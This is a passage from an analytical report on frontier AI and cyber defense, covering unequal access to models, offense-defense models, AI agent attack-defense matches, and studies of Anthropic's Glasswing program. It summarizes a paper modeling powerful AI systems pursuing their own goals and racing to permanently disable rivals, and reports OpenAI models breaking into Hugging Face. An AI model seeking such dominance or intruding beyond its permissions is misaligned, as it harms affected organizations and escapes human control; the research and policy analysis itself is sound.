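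Adrian and colleagues note that AI is less effective against custom-built systems, which it has had less exposure to, and that banks can partly make up for unrepaired flaws with other precautions, such as closer monitoring of transactions. The IMF expects the protection that comes from unusual software to erode quickly as models improve. Its analysis is a reasoned warning and does not measure how many more attacks poorer countries suffer.

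Poorer countries might be able to use defenses that richer ones develop, either by copying a cheap procedure, as airports around the world copied security checks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, or by buying finished protection from abroad. But a pessimist would say that no cheap procedure is likely to be enough against the worst attacks, and that most defenses depend on engineers, competent institutions and reliable infrastructure, which a country can't simply copy. Buying protection also creates dependence. Suppose hackers keep breaking into a region's new digital bank until its founders give up, and a foreign company then sells the region a secure system. The region gets its bank, but it never trains the people who could run one, and the seller can raise the price or threaten to withdraw the service.

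The pessimist is mostly right about institutions, but less so about software. Once a company has written a patch, giving it to another million computers costs almost nothing. A free patch was not enough to stop WannaCry, even in rich countries, and Britain's National Health Service was among the victims. Buying protection makes a defender dependent on the seller, but the protection can still work, and a bank that is losing money to thieves may sensibly accept that dependence. How much weak defenders gain will also differ between India, which has a large software industry, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

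A narrower version of the pessimist's claim is harder to dispute. A developer that judges a dangerous model safe to release because American and European organizations can now defend themselves has not shown that the release is safe for places that cannot.

### Automatic updates and AI staff

One reply is that weak defenders do not need to do much themselves. When an organization uses cloud-based email or accounting software, the provider repairs it, often without the customer noticing. Murphy and Stone agree that cloud services get repairs faster than software on an organization's own machines. When Google or Microsoft uses a frontier model to fix a product, a small charity that uses the product benefits even if it has never heard of the model.

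Security handled by cloud providers is probably the strongest reason to expect trailing-edge organizations to gain something from AI. It works best for standard office software and much less well for hospital scanners, pump controllers and programs written in-house 15 years ago. A cloud provider also can't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing impostor. And if thousands of organizations depend on one provider, a single failure at that provider affects all of them at once, which is one of the IMF's main worries about banks.

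AI might also do the work of the security staff that these organizations can't hire. It can search a network for forgotten machines, a search that would probably have found Equifax's old application. It can also identify flaws that don't need repair because the organization never switched on the affected feature. Murphy and Stone accept these benefits but expect them to arrive slowly, because networks differ and someone has to fit the tool to each one. They also noted in 2025 that models were much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. Models have improved much since, so that obstacle has presumably shrunk. In three weeks last spring, businesses used one of Anthropic's public models to repair over 2,100 flaws, mostly in code they controlled.

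AI cannot supply authority in the same way. An agent that installs software fixes across a hospital needs permission to change almost every system, and someone has to decide when it may restart a machine that patients depend on. The agent also becomes a target, since an attacker who hijacks it gets the same permissions. Few organizations seem ready for this. In the British survey, 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and only about a quarter of that group had any procedures for managing its security risks.

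### Services instead of credits

Model credits, such as OpenAI's $1 billion, leave the recipient to do most of the work. Several proposals would supply more of it.

| Form of help | What the organization receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model credits | Use of a model | Set it up, check its findings, then repair and install |
| Subsidized audit | A list of weaknesses | Decide what to fix, and fix it |
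| Managed security service | Outside staff who watch the network and respond to attacks | Grant access and approve disruptive changes |
| Embedded engineers | People who fit tools to its systems | Keep the tools working after they leave |
| Cloud software | Repairs that the provider installs | Move its data and prepare for outages |

Murphy and Stone want governments to subsidize or provide audits for organizations without security experts. Aspen Digital's *States Are Leading on Cyber Volunteering* describes such a program in Indiana, where two universities assess the risks of hundreds of local governments. Audits help organizations that don't know where they are weak, but Equifax was breached even after having one. Audits would help more if they came with money and people to fix the problems they find. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Grant Program to Enhance State and Local Government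 AI Capacity* similarly recommends that AI grants pay for working systems, such as in wastewater plants, rather than reports about problems.

Ee and Kraprayoon's proposal comes closest to giving defenders a finished service. They compare the task to Operation Warp Speed, the American program that sped up the development and delivery of Covid-19 vaccines. The government would decide which defenders need help most, pay for tools that fit their working conditions, and then send engineers to install them. The second step might resemble UPGRADE, an existing program through which the US health research agency ARPA-H is spending over $40 million on automatic repair tools for hospitals. One UPGRADE team is building a simulated hospital to test the tools. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that companies won't do enough of this on their own, because trailing-edge organizations are a small, fragmented market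 for security products.

The quickest way to reach many organizations is through the security companies and cloud providers that already serve them. But this leaves out organizations with no provider, including about three quarters of British charities. Public services could fill some of the gap. Texas and Louisiana fund regional centers that monitor networks, and volunteers in several states help organizations that can't pay. *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, published by IAPS, a think tank where Kraprayoon works, calls for direct AI-based defensive services modeled on those CISA already runs.

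Finished services are expensive because they need people, who are scarce, and use a model constantly. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimated that Claude Mythos cost about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. The price has since fallen by about two thirds, but cheaper models still make sense for routine monitoring. Credits are at least quick to hand out, and they suit an organization with a competent security team and a small budget.

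These services don't help much when an organization could protect itself but chooses not to. For such cases, Murphy and Stone propose letting people sue a company that loses their data after failing to take reasonable precautions. The law would set the minimum precautions. The threat of lawsuits might have persuaded Equifax to follow its auditors' advice. It would do little for a rural clinic with nobody to install the updates, and Murphy and Stone acknowledge that it may not change much at small organizations.

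Help of this kind mostly stops at national borders because taxpayers fund it. Ee and Kraprayoon want the United States to offer allies engineers and adapted tools as well as access to models. For poorer countries, Adrian and colleagues recommend technical assistance and suggest using the limited computing power available to check the custom software behind payment systems and markets. Repairing a flaw in that software can protect every bank that relies on the same program, provided the vendor has the staff to write the fix and the banks can install it.

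## How unequal access changes the balance between attack and defense

AI can make both attackers and defenders more capable, and which side gains the advantage depends partly on how capable both already were. In the best-known analysis, attackers gain at first and defenders later, provided both sides keep improving. A defender without a good model, or without people to act on what it finds, stops improving and may never reach the stage where defense wins.

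### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how an attacker's prospects change when both sides increase their investment by the same proportion. In their example, a country builds a wall along its border. A complete wall is worth much more than twice as much as half a wall, which an attacker can simply go around. Before the Second World War, France fortified only part of its eastern border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France would plausibly have done better.

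Software flaws follow a similar pattern. When an attacker and a defender each search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, and the attacker can use the ones the defender missed. At first, more searching by both sides gives the attacker more of these missed flaws. But a system has a limited number of flaws, and a defender that keeps investing eventually finds nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "offensive-then-defensive scaling."

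The result depends on the assumption that the defender's investment grows along with the attacker's. This is roughly true when Google defends against a foreign intelligence service, but not when a clinic with no AI model defends against criminals who have a new one.

Harvard's Belfer Center has published a warning against calling all of cyberspace "offense dominant," because the balance between attack and defense only makes sense for a specific operation between specific adversaries.

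### A model of flaw discovery

Suppose that a system has *N* flaws. An attacker finds each one with probability *a*, and the defender finds and repairs each one first with probability *d*, independently of the attacker. The expected number of flaws the attacker can use is

*N* × *a* × (1 − *d*).

This is Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, written with probabilities instead of amounts of effort. The table shows the result for a system with 100 flaws.

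| Situation | *a* | *d* | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides weak | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.75 |
| Both sides moderate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Both sides strong | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.75 |
| Only the attacker improves | 0.95 | 0.05 | 90.25 |
| Defender ahead | 0.5 | 0.95 | 2.5 |

If the two sides improve together, the number of usable flaws rises from about 5 to 25 and then falls back. A small, equal improvement on both sides helps the attacker while *a* + *d* is less than 1, and helps the defender once the sum exceeds 1. If the defender's skill stays at 0.05, the number of usable flaws keeps growing in proportion to the attacker's skill, to 19 times its starting value.

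Repairs also become more valuable as attackers improve. When an attacker finds only 5% of flaws, most of the flaws a defender repairs would never have been used. Five repairs then remove, on average, only 0.25 flaws that the attacker could have used. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued on similar grounds that defenders' searches for flaws barely hinder attackers. But when the attacker finds 95% of flaws, the same five repairs remove an average of 4.75 usable ones. Withholding a model from a defender therefore does more damage once attackers have a strong model of their own.

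The formula gives an average, which can be misleading if a single flaw is enough to cause a disaster. Even when both sides are at 0.95, the attacker has a more than 99% chance of holding at least one usable flaw. To bring that chance below 50%, the defender would have to repair over 99% of all flaws first. The risk is usually lower, because one flaw rarely gives an attacker control of a whole network, and attackers often need to combine several.

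### What the model leaves out

In the model, the number of flaws is fixed, but in practice programmers keep adding new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe think better automated tools would clearly favor defense in the long run only if defenders could find most flaws faster than new ones appear. An organization that uses temporary credits to scan its software once will accumulate undetected flaws again as the software changes.

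The two sides may also use the same tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that the flaws found by automated tools may overlap more than those found by human experts, which would help the defender. In the extreme case, the side with the weaker model finds nothing that the other side misses. If each side finds 50 of 100 flaws, the attacker has no usable flaws instead of 25. If the attacker finds 95 and the defender finds 5, the attacker still has 90. Using the same tools therefore helps a defender a lot when its access is as good as the attacker's and hardly at all when it is far behind.

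Defenders can also catch an attacker who has already found a way in. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models an intrusion as a race between getting past successive defenses and being noticed, and finds that the chance of a breach depends heavily on the two sides' relative speed. Suppose, for example, that an attacker has to pass five layers of defense and is as likely to be caught at each as to get through. The attacker gets past all five about 3% of the time. If the attacker speeds up enough to be twice as likely to get through each layer as to be caught, the success rate rises to about 13%.

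Instead of matching that speed everywhere, a defender can slow the attacker down by requiring a person to approve risky actions, limiting how fast anyone can transfer data, or locking accounts after failed logins. These measures don't need a frontier model, but someone has to set them up and be available to approve the risky actions.

Finally, the model omits deterrence and recovery. Estonia has defended itself against a much larger adversary since 2007, when a wave of cyberattacks hit the whole country. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a strategy for a country that expects to remain the weaker side. The country should make attacks require more resources, decide in advance which functions must not fail, and tell the public promptly what has happened, so that an attacker cannot make the government look helpless. The aim is to keep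 successful attacks from being decisive. This is good advice for a state that cannot get the best models, but it works better against an adversary seeking political effect than against a thief, who profits from a successful attack however well the government communicates.

### Attackers who move to softer targets

The flaw-discovery model has one attacker and one defender, but real attackers can choose among many targets. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists this choice among the attacker's natural advantages. If a trusted-access program protects some organizations well, criminals may attack less protected ones instead.

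Suppose criminals can carry out 100 attacks a year on 1,000 similar organizations, so each faces a 10% chance of attack. If 200 become so secure that criminals avoid them, the risk to the other 800 rises to 12.5%. If 900 become secure, the last 100 can each expect about one attack a year. The harm from displacement is therefore small for each unprotected organization when few others have good protection, but large for the last ones without it.

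This example assumes that the number of attacks stays the same. Some criminals would probably give up if only poor targets remained, although cheaper attacks make more of those targets worth attacking. How easily attackers switch targets also depends on what they want. A ransomware gang can extort money from almost anyone, but a spy who wants one ministry's files gains nothing by hacking a charity instead. The extent of displacement in practice is largely unmeasured, so it is more a reason to monitor what happens to excluded organizations than a proven harm of helping the others.

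### Harm that spreads back to protected organizations

A well-protected organization can still suffer when attackers break into a weaker one whose software, data or services it depends on. Suppose a bank has 20 suppliers, and each has a 2% chance per year of a break-in that reaches the bank. The chance of at least one such break-in is about 33% per year, however good the bank's own code is. The bank can reduce this risk by limiting what its suppliers can access, but it can't eliminate it without giving up the suppliers.

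Producer states have a selfish reason to share defensive tools with allies. During the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models, the cybersecurity scholar Peter Swire told Scientific American that the United States damages its own security if allies' critical infrastructure suffers because they cannot get the best defensive tools.

Protection spreads through the same connections, since customers who have never used a frontier model also benefit from a supplier's repairs if they install them.

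### When one side gets the technology first

The flaw-discovery model largely leaves out time, although much of the argument over access is about how long some people have to wait. *The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, models a contest in which timing decides the outcome. It examines a struggle between very powerful AI systems, each pursuing its own goals, and whether the first could permanently disable the others.

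Three lengths of time matter: the lag between the leader and the next system (*L*), the time needed to prepare and carry out an attack (*A*), and the time needed to set up a defense (*D*). The leader's attack succeeds if

*A* < *L* + *D*.

The follower has to make up for its late start as well as build its defense. If the lag is longer than the attack takes, even an instant defense fails. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider cases where the lag, the attack time and the defense time are all uncertain. If we treat the units as days, the leader is almost certain to win when the lag averages 60 days, the attack 6 and the defense 3. The leader's chance is about 0.3% when the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defense 3.

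When the follower attacks the leader, the lag protects the defender. The attack succeeds only if *L* + *A* < *D*, where *L* is the lag, *A* is the time needed to prepare the attack, and *D* is the time needed to repair the flaws. A developer tries to create this situation when it gives defenders a head start. Suppose a hospital needs 95 days to find and repair its flaws, and an attacker with the same model needs 5 days to prepare an attack. If the hospital gets the model 90 days before the attacker, it has barely enough time to finish. If the attacker gets it 90 days earlier instead, the hospital is exposed to any attack that takes less than 185 days to prepare.

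A head start is useful only to an organization that can finish its repairs before it ends. Given how slowly the organizations in Verizon's study installed fixes, 90 days would be long enough for some of them but of little use to others.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let each AI decide whether attacking is worthwhile. If a failed attack would leave an AI no worse off than doing nothing, it will attack whenever it sees any chance of success. The risk of retaliation or lost trade can change that decision. Uncertainty about who is ahead can change it too, because a system that might be behind has more reason to defend itself before a rival strikes. Adding more systems also favors defense, because one that wants to dominate has to defeat all the others.

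That last conclusion does not apply to ordinary crime. A ransomware gang needs only one victim and isn't trying to defeat everyone, so more potential victims make its work easier. The models also assume that a successful attack permanently disables the loser, which almost no cyberattack does. The models' conclusions about timing apply to computer security better than their conclusions about who will choose to attack.

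### A competition between AI attackers and defenders

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested AI agents as both attackers and defenders in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for practicing hacking. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical computers with security flaws. Each team had one agent attacking the other team's computer and another defending its own. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

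The attacking agents got into the other computer in 28.3% of cases, while the defending agents patched at least one flaw in 54.3%. These figures make defense look stronger than it was, because patching one flaw is a low standard. When Balassone and colleagues also required the defender to keep the computer's services running throughout, the success rate fell to 23.9%, because defending agents had often broken something by changing settings that were not vulnerable. When the defender also had to keep every attacker out, the rate fell to 15.2%.

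| Outcome | Share of the 46 teams |
|---|---|
| Attacker gained access | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept services running | 23.9% |
| Patched, kept services running and had no intrusion | 15.2% |

Under the two stricter standards, the difference between attack and defense was not statistically significant. Balassone and colleagues describe this as near parity, but 46 teams are too few to establish that. Under the standard that required running services, the data are consistent with anything from a 14-point advantage for defenders to a 22-point advantage for attackers.

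Several other features limit how well the study's results apply to real networks. Most attacks take longer than 15 minutes, people sometimes had to redirect the agents, and the model is now well over a year old. Two of the researchers, including the lead author, work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents. Both sides also used the same model, so the study doesn't test unequal access. Its most useful finding is probably that a defender's success depends heavily on whether it has to keep the system running, as hospitals and water utilities do.

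### OpenAI's "defender's window"

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argued that the world was in a "defender's window," a limited period before advanced hacking abilities become widely available. OpenAI calls the defenders' lead a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage." It wants governments to require AI developers and the companies that run their models to secure their systems, and to pay attention to old problems such as weak access controls and underfunded software maintenance.

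OpenAI's *Defense Factory* gives two reasons why defenders should be ahead. They can show an AI agent their own code directly, and they can use frontier models while attackers have to rely on weaker open-weight ones. OpenAI used its newest security model this way on its own systems, in a campaign that involved more than 250 people and that few organizations could copy.

In the flaw-discovery model, a window is a period when *d* can rise before *a* does. If *d* reaches 0.95 while *a* is 0.5, attackers have 2.5 usable flaws, and only 4.75 once they catch up. Defenders who make no repairs during the window then face 90.25 usable flaws. Repaired flaws stay repaired, so the benefit lasts after the window closes, but only for defenders who made repairs during it.

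OpenAI has not measured how long the window will last. Its page charts defenders staying ahead of widely available models but labels the curves illustrative. OpenAI also sells the products it recommends. Outside estimates vary. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, most assessments hold that China either already has models with comparable hacking abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. Lawfare reports that the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) thinks it is no longer possible to keep powerful offensive AI out of malicious hands.

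Attackers can also gain a temporary advantage by accident. This happened in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and commercial models refused to help the defenders. OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged that the company had underestimated what its models could do outside a test.

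OpenAI responded in August by offering vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with fewer refusals. Days earlier, it had postponed a stronger model, Astra, which had shown critical hacking abilities in testing. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described frequent refusals as a common complaint among defenders.

### Saxe's case for wide release

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that strong hacking abilities should be widely available in closed models, with monitoring to catch abuse. Saxe expects attackers to avoid closed models anyway, because the developers' security teams watch for misuse and block it. Attackers can instead remove the safeguards from open-weight models and train them further for hacking, so restrictions mostly affect people who follow the rules.

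Saxe also thinks defenders can make better use of AI than attackers can, because they are far more numerous, have more computing power and can check their software before anyone else sees it. On this view, skilled attackers gain less because they can already break into almost any organization with traditional methods. By mid-2026, AI that writes convincing phishing messages had been available for a few years without transforming crime. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe extends the argument to students, hobbyists and academics, whose predecessors invented many of the methods that security teams now use.

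Saxe goes further than most supporters of wide access by also calling for stronger American open-weight models. These would help some attackers, but Saxe considers it more dangerous for democracies to run much of their infrastructure on models that China controls. The Council on Foreign Relations article on American AI credibility takes a similar position on access in general, arguing that as many defenders as possible should have the tools even if some malicious users get them.

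If experts can already break in almost anywhere, AI may add little to what they can do. But it also lets people without their skills attempt the same attacks, which weakens the argument about skilled attackers. Murphy and Stone think the shortage of experts used to protect neglected organizations. Having many defenders helps in some ways, but each of them is also a target, and most have to install their own fixes.

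Whether wide release helps depends on how much defenders improve. Suppose attackers with open-weight models find 60% of a system's 100 flaws, while the defender finds and repairs 5% first. The attackers have 57 usable flaws. Suppose that releasing a stronger model then raises the attackers' share to 80%. If the defender's share rises to 50%, the number of usable flaws falls to 40, and the release has made the system safer. If the defender's share rises only to 20%, the number rises to 64. The defender's share has to reach about 29% to keep the number at 57.

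These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the same release could help a software company and harm a rural clinic. Saxe accepts that the effect depends mainly on who adopts the technology and how fast, and wants security experts to concentrate on basic weaknesses such as missing two-factor authentication, outdated software and employees with more access than they need. OpenAI wants much the same work done during its window. Saxe and OpenAI disagree mainly about whether keeping the strongest abilities from the public gains enough time to justify leaving out some defenders. Saxe's argument gets stronger as open-weight models catch up.

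### Biological and military threats

The conclusions about timing and unequal investment apply in other fields too, but there defenders may never catch up. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) explains why openness often helps software defenders: patches are fairly easy to make, usually solve the whole problem and reach users through automatic updates. Vaccines, by contrast, have to pass trials, factories must make them, and people must agree to take them. If a vaccine takes 300 days, including 30 for design, an AI that designs it ten times as fast saves only 27 days.

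Having a better model than the attacker may not help a defender at all. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable system for predicting protein structures might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker system. A single release of a contagious disease could also harm people everywhere, including those with excellent defenses. In biology, the chance that at least one attack succeeds therefore matters more than the average number of successful attacks, and Saxe's argument for giving many people a capability that some will misuse is much less convincing.

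Which side benefits when both add weapons may depend on the kind of weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect missile attacks on a ship to keep favoring the attacker as both sides add missiles. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting and the ship fires two at every incoming missile, 4% get through. That is less than one missile out of 10 on average, but 40 out of 1,000. A ship can't surround itself with a wall of interceptors because they would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might be able to form one because they can hover and coordinate, so a contest between drone swarms could eventually favor defense, though Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain.

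A stronger defense does not always make states safer. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* gives the example of ballistic missile defense, which can be very destabilizing. The usual explanation is that a state that can block retaliation has less to fear from striking first, so its rivals may treat its defenses as a threat.

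## What happened when a few firms received a stronger model first

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a few large firms access to Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from most others, which offers a test of whether a head start helps defenders. Over the next six months, those firms disclosed far more flaws in their own products and fixed reported flaws about as quickly as before. But attackers exploited roughly as many flaws in those products as they had earlier, so it is still unclear whether the firms' users became safer.

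### Comparing firms with and without the model

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, measured the program's effects from public records. When a company or researcher discloses a software flaw through the industry's shared system, the flaw gets a numbered record called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The record gives the publication date, the affected products and often who found the flaw. Mosk combined these records with catalogs of known attacks. The data cover 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026, including 720 that appear only in China's national database.

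The firms with access, called "Glasswing firms" below, are the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk mainly compares them with 267 Chinese firms, such as Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda, because Anthropic's ownership rules barred all of them for the whole period. Adding Russian firms changes the results almost not at all, since the nine in the sample published only ten flaws in the year studied. Another comparison uses 26 large firms from other countries, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel. That comparison ends in May 2026 because some of these firms may have joined when Anthropic expanded the program in June.

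AI tools were improving everywhere, so the Glasswing firms might have found more flaws after April even without access to the stronger model. Mosk therefore uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same months. Suppose a Glasswing firm goes from 20 published flaws a month to 50, while a comparison firm goes from 4 to 5. The Glasswing firm's count grew 2.5-fold and the other's 1.25-fold, so the estimated effect of access is a doubling (2.5 ÷ 1.25). Permanent differences between the firms, such as size, don't affect the estimate.

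The method gives the right answer only if both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without the program. Nobody can observe that, but two checks support it. The groups' disclosures did not detectably diverge in the months before the firms had the model. When Mosk pretended that the program had begun a year earlier, the method found no effect.

China requires firms to report flaws to a ministry within two days and forbids researchers to publish details before a fix exists. These strict rules do not distort the comparison if they stayed the same, but tightening them after April would have reduced Chinese disclosures for reasons unrelated to AI. Mosk finds no sign that China tightened them. The number of flaws that Chinese firms published themselves rose from 46 to 62 a month, and the share published through independent organizations hardly changed. Chinese authorities could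 still have withheld flaws that never reached a public database.

### How many more flaws the firms published

Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120%. The average Glasswing firm had published 29 flaws a month, so the rise amounts to about 36 more per firm each month. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 13 such firms. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from a 46% rise to a 229% rise. Mosk calculated this range in 12 ways, and one of the resulting ranges included no rise.

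The additional flaws included serious ones. High-impact flaws, which allow more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%, or 23 more per firm each month. Flaws that an attacker can use over a network without an account roughly doubled, as did flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks. Recognizing flaws of this last kind requires some understanding of how the software is meant to behave.

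The firms also do not seem to have been clearing a backlog of old reports. A backlog would have included many identification numbers reserved long before publication, but the median time between reserving a number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22.

The rise differed greatly between firms, as Mosk's monthly averages for a few of them show.

| Firm | Access to the program | Flaws per month before launch | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
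|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Launch partner | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Google | Launch partner | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Apple | Launch partner | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Linux Foundation | Launch partner | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Oracle | Not a launch partner | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Adobe | Not a launch partner | 64 | 53 | 144 |
| Huawei | Barred | 19 | 16 | 12 |
| Tenda | Barred | 42 | 49 | 30 |

The average across the 13 Glasswing firms rose from 29 flaws a month to 116, mostly because of Microsoft and Google. Mosk's main estimate is smaller because it measures proportional growth and weights every firm equally.

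The comparison with the 26 large non-Chinese firms gives a much smaller and only weakly significant rise of about 40%. The data are consistent with anything from a slight fall to a doubling. The 40% figure is probably too low for the program as a whole, because it covers only April and May, before most of the increase. Some of the comparison firms may also have had the model already, since Anthropic did not name most participants other than the launch partners. Anthropic's May update describes Cloudflare, one of Mosk's 26 firms, as a partner.

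### How much of the rise came from Mythos

The best evidence that the model itself made a difference is the rise in flaws found by firms' own security teams. The average Glasswing firm published about 4 flaws a month credited in its records to its own team before the program, and 32 a month afterwards. The timing also fits, since disclosures began to rise in March, when launch partners already had early access.

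But reports from outsiders also tripled, from 18 a month per firm to 54, and they account for more of the total increase than internal finds. Most independent researchers had no access to Mythos. Many of the additional reports came from people who had not been credited with finding a flaw in 2024, and better public AI tools may well have helped them. Some of this increase would presumably have happened without Glasswing.

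Chinese firms could not use Anthropic's public models either. When Mosk separates out the effect of Claude Opus 4.6, a public model released in February, the rise associated with Mythos falls from about 120% to 63%. This correction may go too far, because it counts the effect of the partners' early use of Mythos in March as an effect of Opus 4.6. Mosk does not separately account for OpenAI's restricted security models, although several launch partners were also in OpenAI's program and Chinese firms were not.

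Access to Mythos probably raised disclosures substantially, but "more than doubled" is likely too high an estimate of the effect of Mythos alone. The Chinese firms had their own AI tools, so the study compares a stronger model with weaker ones rather than with no AI.

Anthropic chose firms with large security teams and software that much of the world depends on, rather than a random sample. The study therefore gives little indication of what other organizations, such as a hospital or a small software company, would do with the same model.

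### Flaws found, published and repaired

Published flaws are only a fraction of those the partners found. In May, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the program's first weeks. By October it had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). More than 33,000 flaws had been rated serious, including some from Anthropic's scans of open-source software. Anthropic expected the true number to be at least five times higher because only some partners had answered its survey.

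These totals come from the company that sells the model, and outsiders cannot check flaws that remain secret. The secrecy makes sense because publishing a flaw before a fix exists would help attackers.

Counts of published flaws are easier to verify. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) found that 1,500 high- and critical-severity flaws were disclosed in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. A later Epoch AI count (2026) put June at about 1,550 and July at about 2,500, and revised the pre-Mythos record to 490. It covers 21 large organizations, several of which, such as Adobe and Samsung, were not launch partners. Epoch AI warns that people may simply have become more interested in looking for flaws. The count has no comparison group, so it is better evidence of the surge's size than of its cause.

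According to Anthropic, Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems by late May, 400 of them serious. But in Mosk's data, Cloudflare published no flaws in April and May and about one a month afterwards. A company that runs its own servers can often fix flaws without a public notice, because its customers have nothing to install. Counts of published flaws therefore understate how many flaws such companies fix, and they omit all those not yet fixed.

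Open-source software has a large queue of reported flaws with no known repair. In May, Anthropic knew of repairs for 97 of the 1,596 flaws it had reported to maintainers, or 6%. By November the share had risen to about 12%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 repairs, about a third of Anthropic's November total, because it relies on Anthropic's public list of individual findings.

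Some reports also turn out to be wrong or unimportant. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Stenberg had assessed 34 by early November, and 19 were not vulnerabilities. Six more were real but of low severity. Outside security firms had confirmed nearly all the findings they reviewed, so curl may be an unusually hard case, or maintainers may apply a stricter standard. VulnCheck also found that Claude tended to rate flaws as more serious than maintainers did.

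### Why repair times stayed the same

More findings could have slowed repairs at the Glasswing firms too. To check, Mosk used flaws from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys them from researchers and reports them to the software's maker. The initiative records when it reports each flaw and publishes a notice once a repair is available. The Glasswing firms took no longer to repair these flaws after April, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

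Even before the program, they had repaired only 28% of the flaws in this sample within 90 days of the report.

Mosk also looked at organizations that package the Linux operating system for users, such as Debian and Red Hat. Their security teams had no access to Mythos but still passed on the Glasswing firms' repairs within a median of one day. This suggests that a repair can spread quickly through well-maintained software even when the organizations passing it on lack the model.

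Both measures count only published flaws, so a growing backlog of unpublished ones would not appear in them. The 13 firms made about 470 additional disclosures a month, while the larger group of partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Part of that difference is the normal delay before publication, and part probably reflects a shortage of people to write and test fixes, which Anthropic described in June as the bottleneck.

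### Why a lower attack rate does not mean fewer attacks

Before the program, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Mosk found that this share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. The data are consistent with anything from almost no change to the near-disappearance of such attacks.

Other versions of the comparison gave mixed results. Over three months, the decline relative to Chinese firms was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, it was significant over three months but not over one. These results are based on few cases. Within three months of publication, attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws, compared with 59 of the Glasswing firms'. Mosk calls the decline suggestive.

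Even if the decline is real, a fall in the share of published flaws that attackers exploit is weak evidence of safety when the number they exploit stays the same. Suppose a firm publishes 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. The firm then uses AI to find and publish another 1,000 that no attacker was using. Attackers still exploit the original 14, but the share is now 0.7%. The firm's users face the same attacks as before, and the share would have fallen just as much if the additional flaws had been worthless.

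The Glasswing firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. This number did not change significantly relative to the large non-Chinese firms, but the data are too thin to rule out a relative fall of about two thirds or a relative rise of almost 40%.

The steady count is still partly good news. Publishing a flaw tells attackers about it, and the number of the firms' flaws with publicly available attack code rose by about two thirds. Attackers could have used the additional disclosures against anyone slow to install repairs, but there is no evidence that they did so in the first three months after publication.

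The firms' users will be safer only if the number of successful attacks eventually falls, especially attacks that use zero-days (flaws that attackers are already using when they become public). The share of zero-days among the Glasswing firms' flaws fell by about 60 to 70%, but the number of zero-days did not change. Mosk points out that a benefit might take longer to appear, because when the program began, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they would use between April and September. The firms also disclose only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect in half a year.

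VulnCheck's figures are ambiguous for the same reason. Attackers have exploited two of the 442 published flaws that it traces to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but it could equally mean that fixes arrived in time. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what attackers would have found without the program.

### Outside researchers moved to other code

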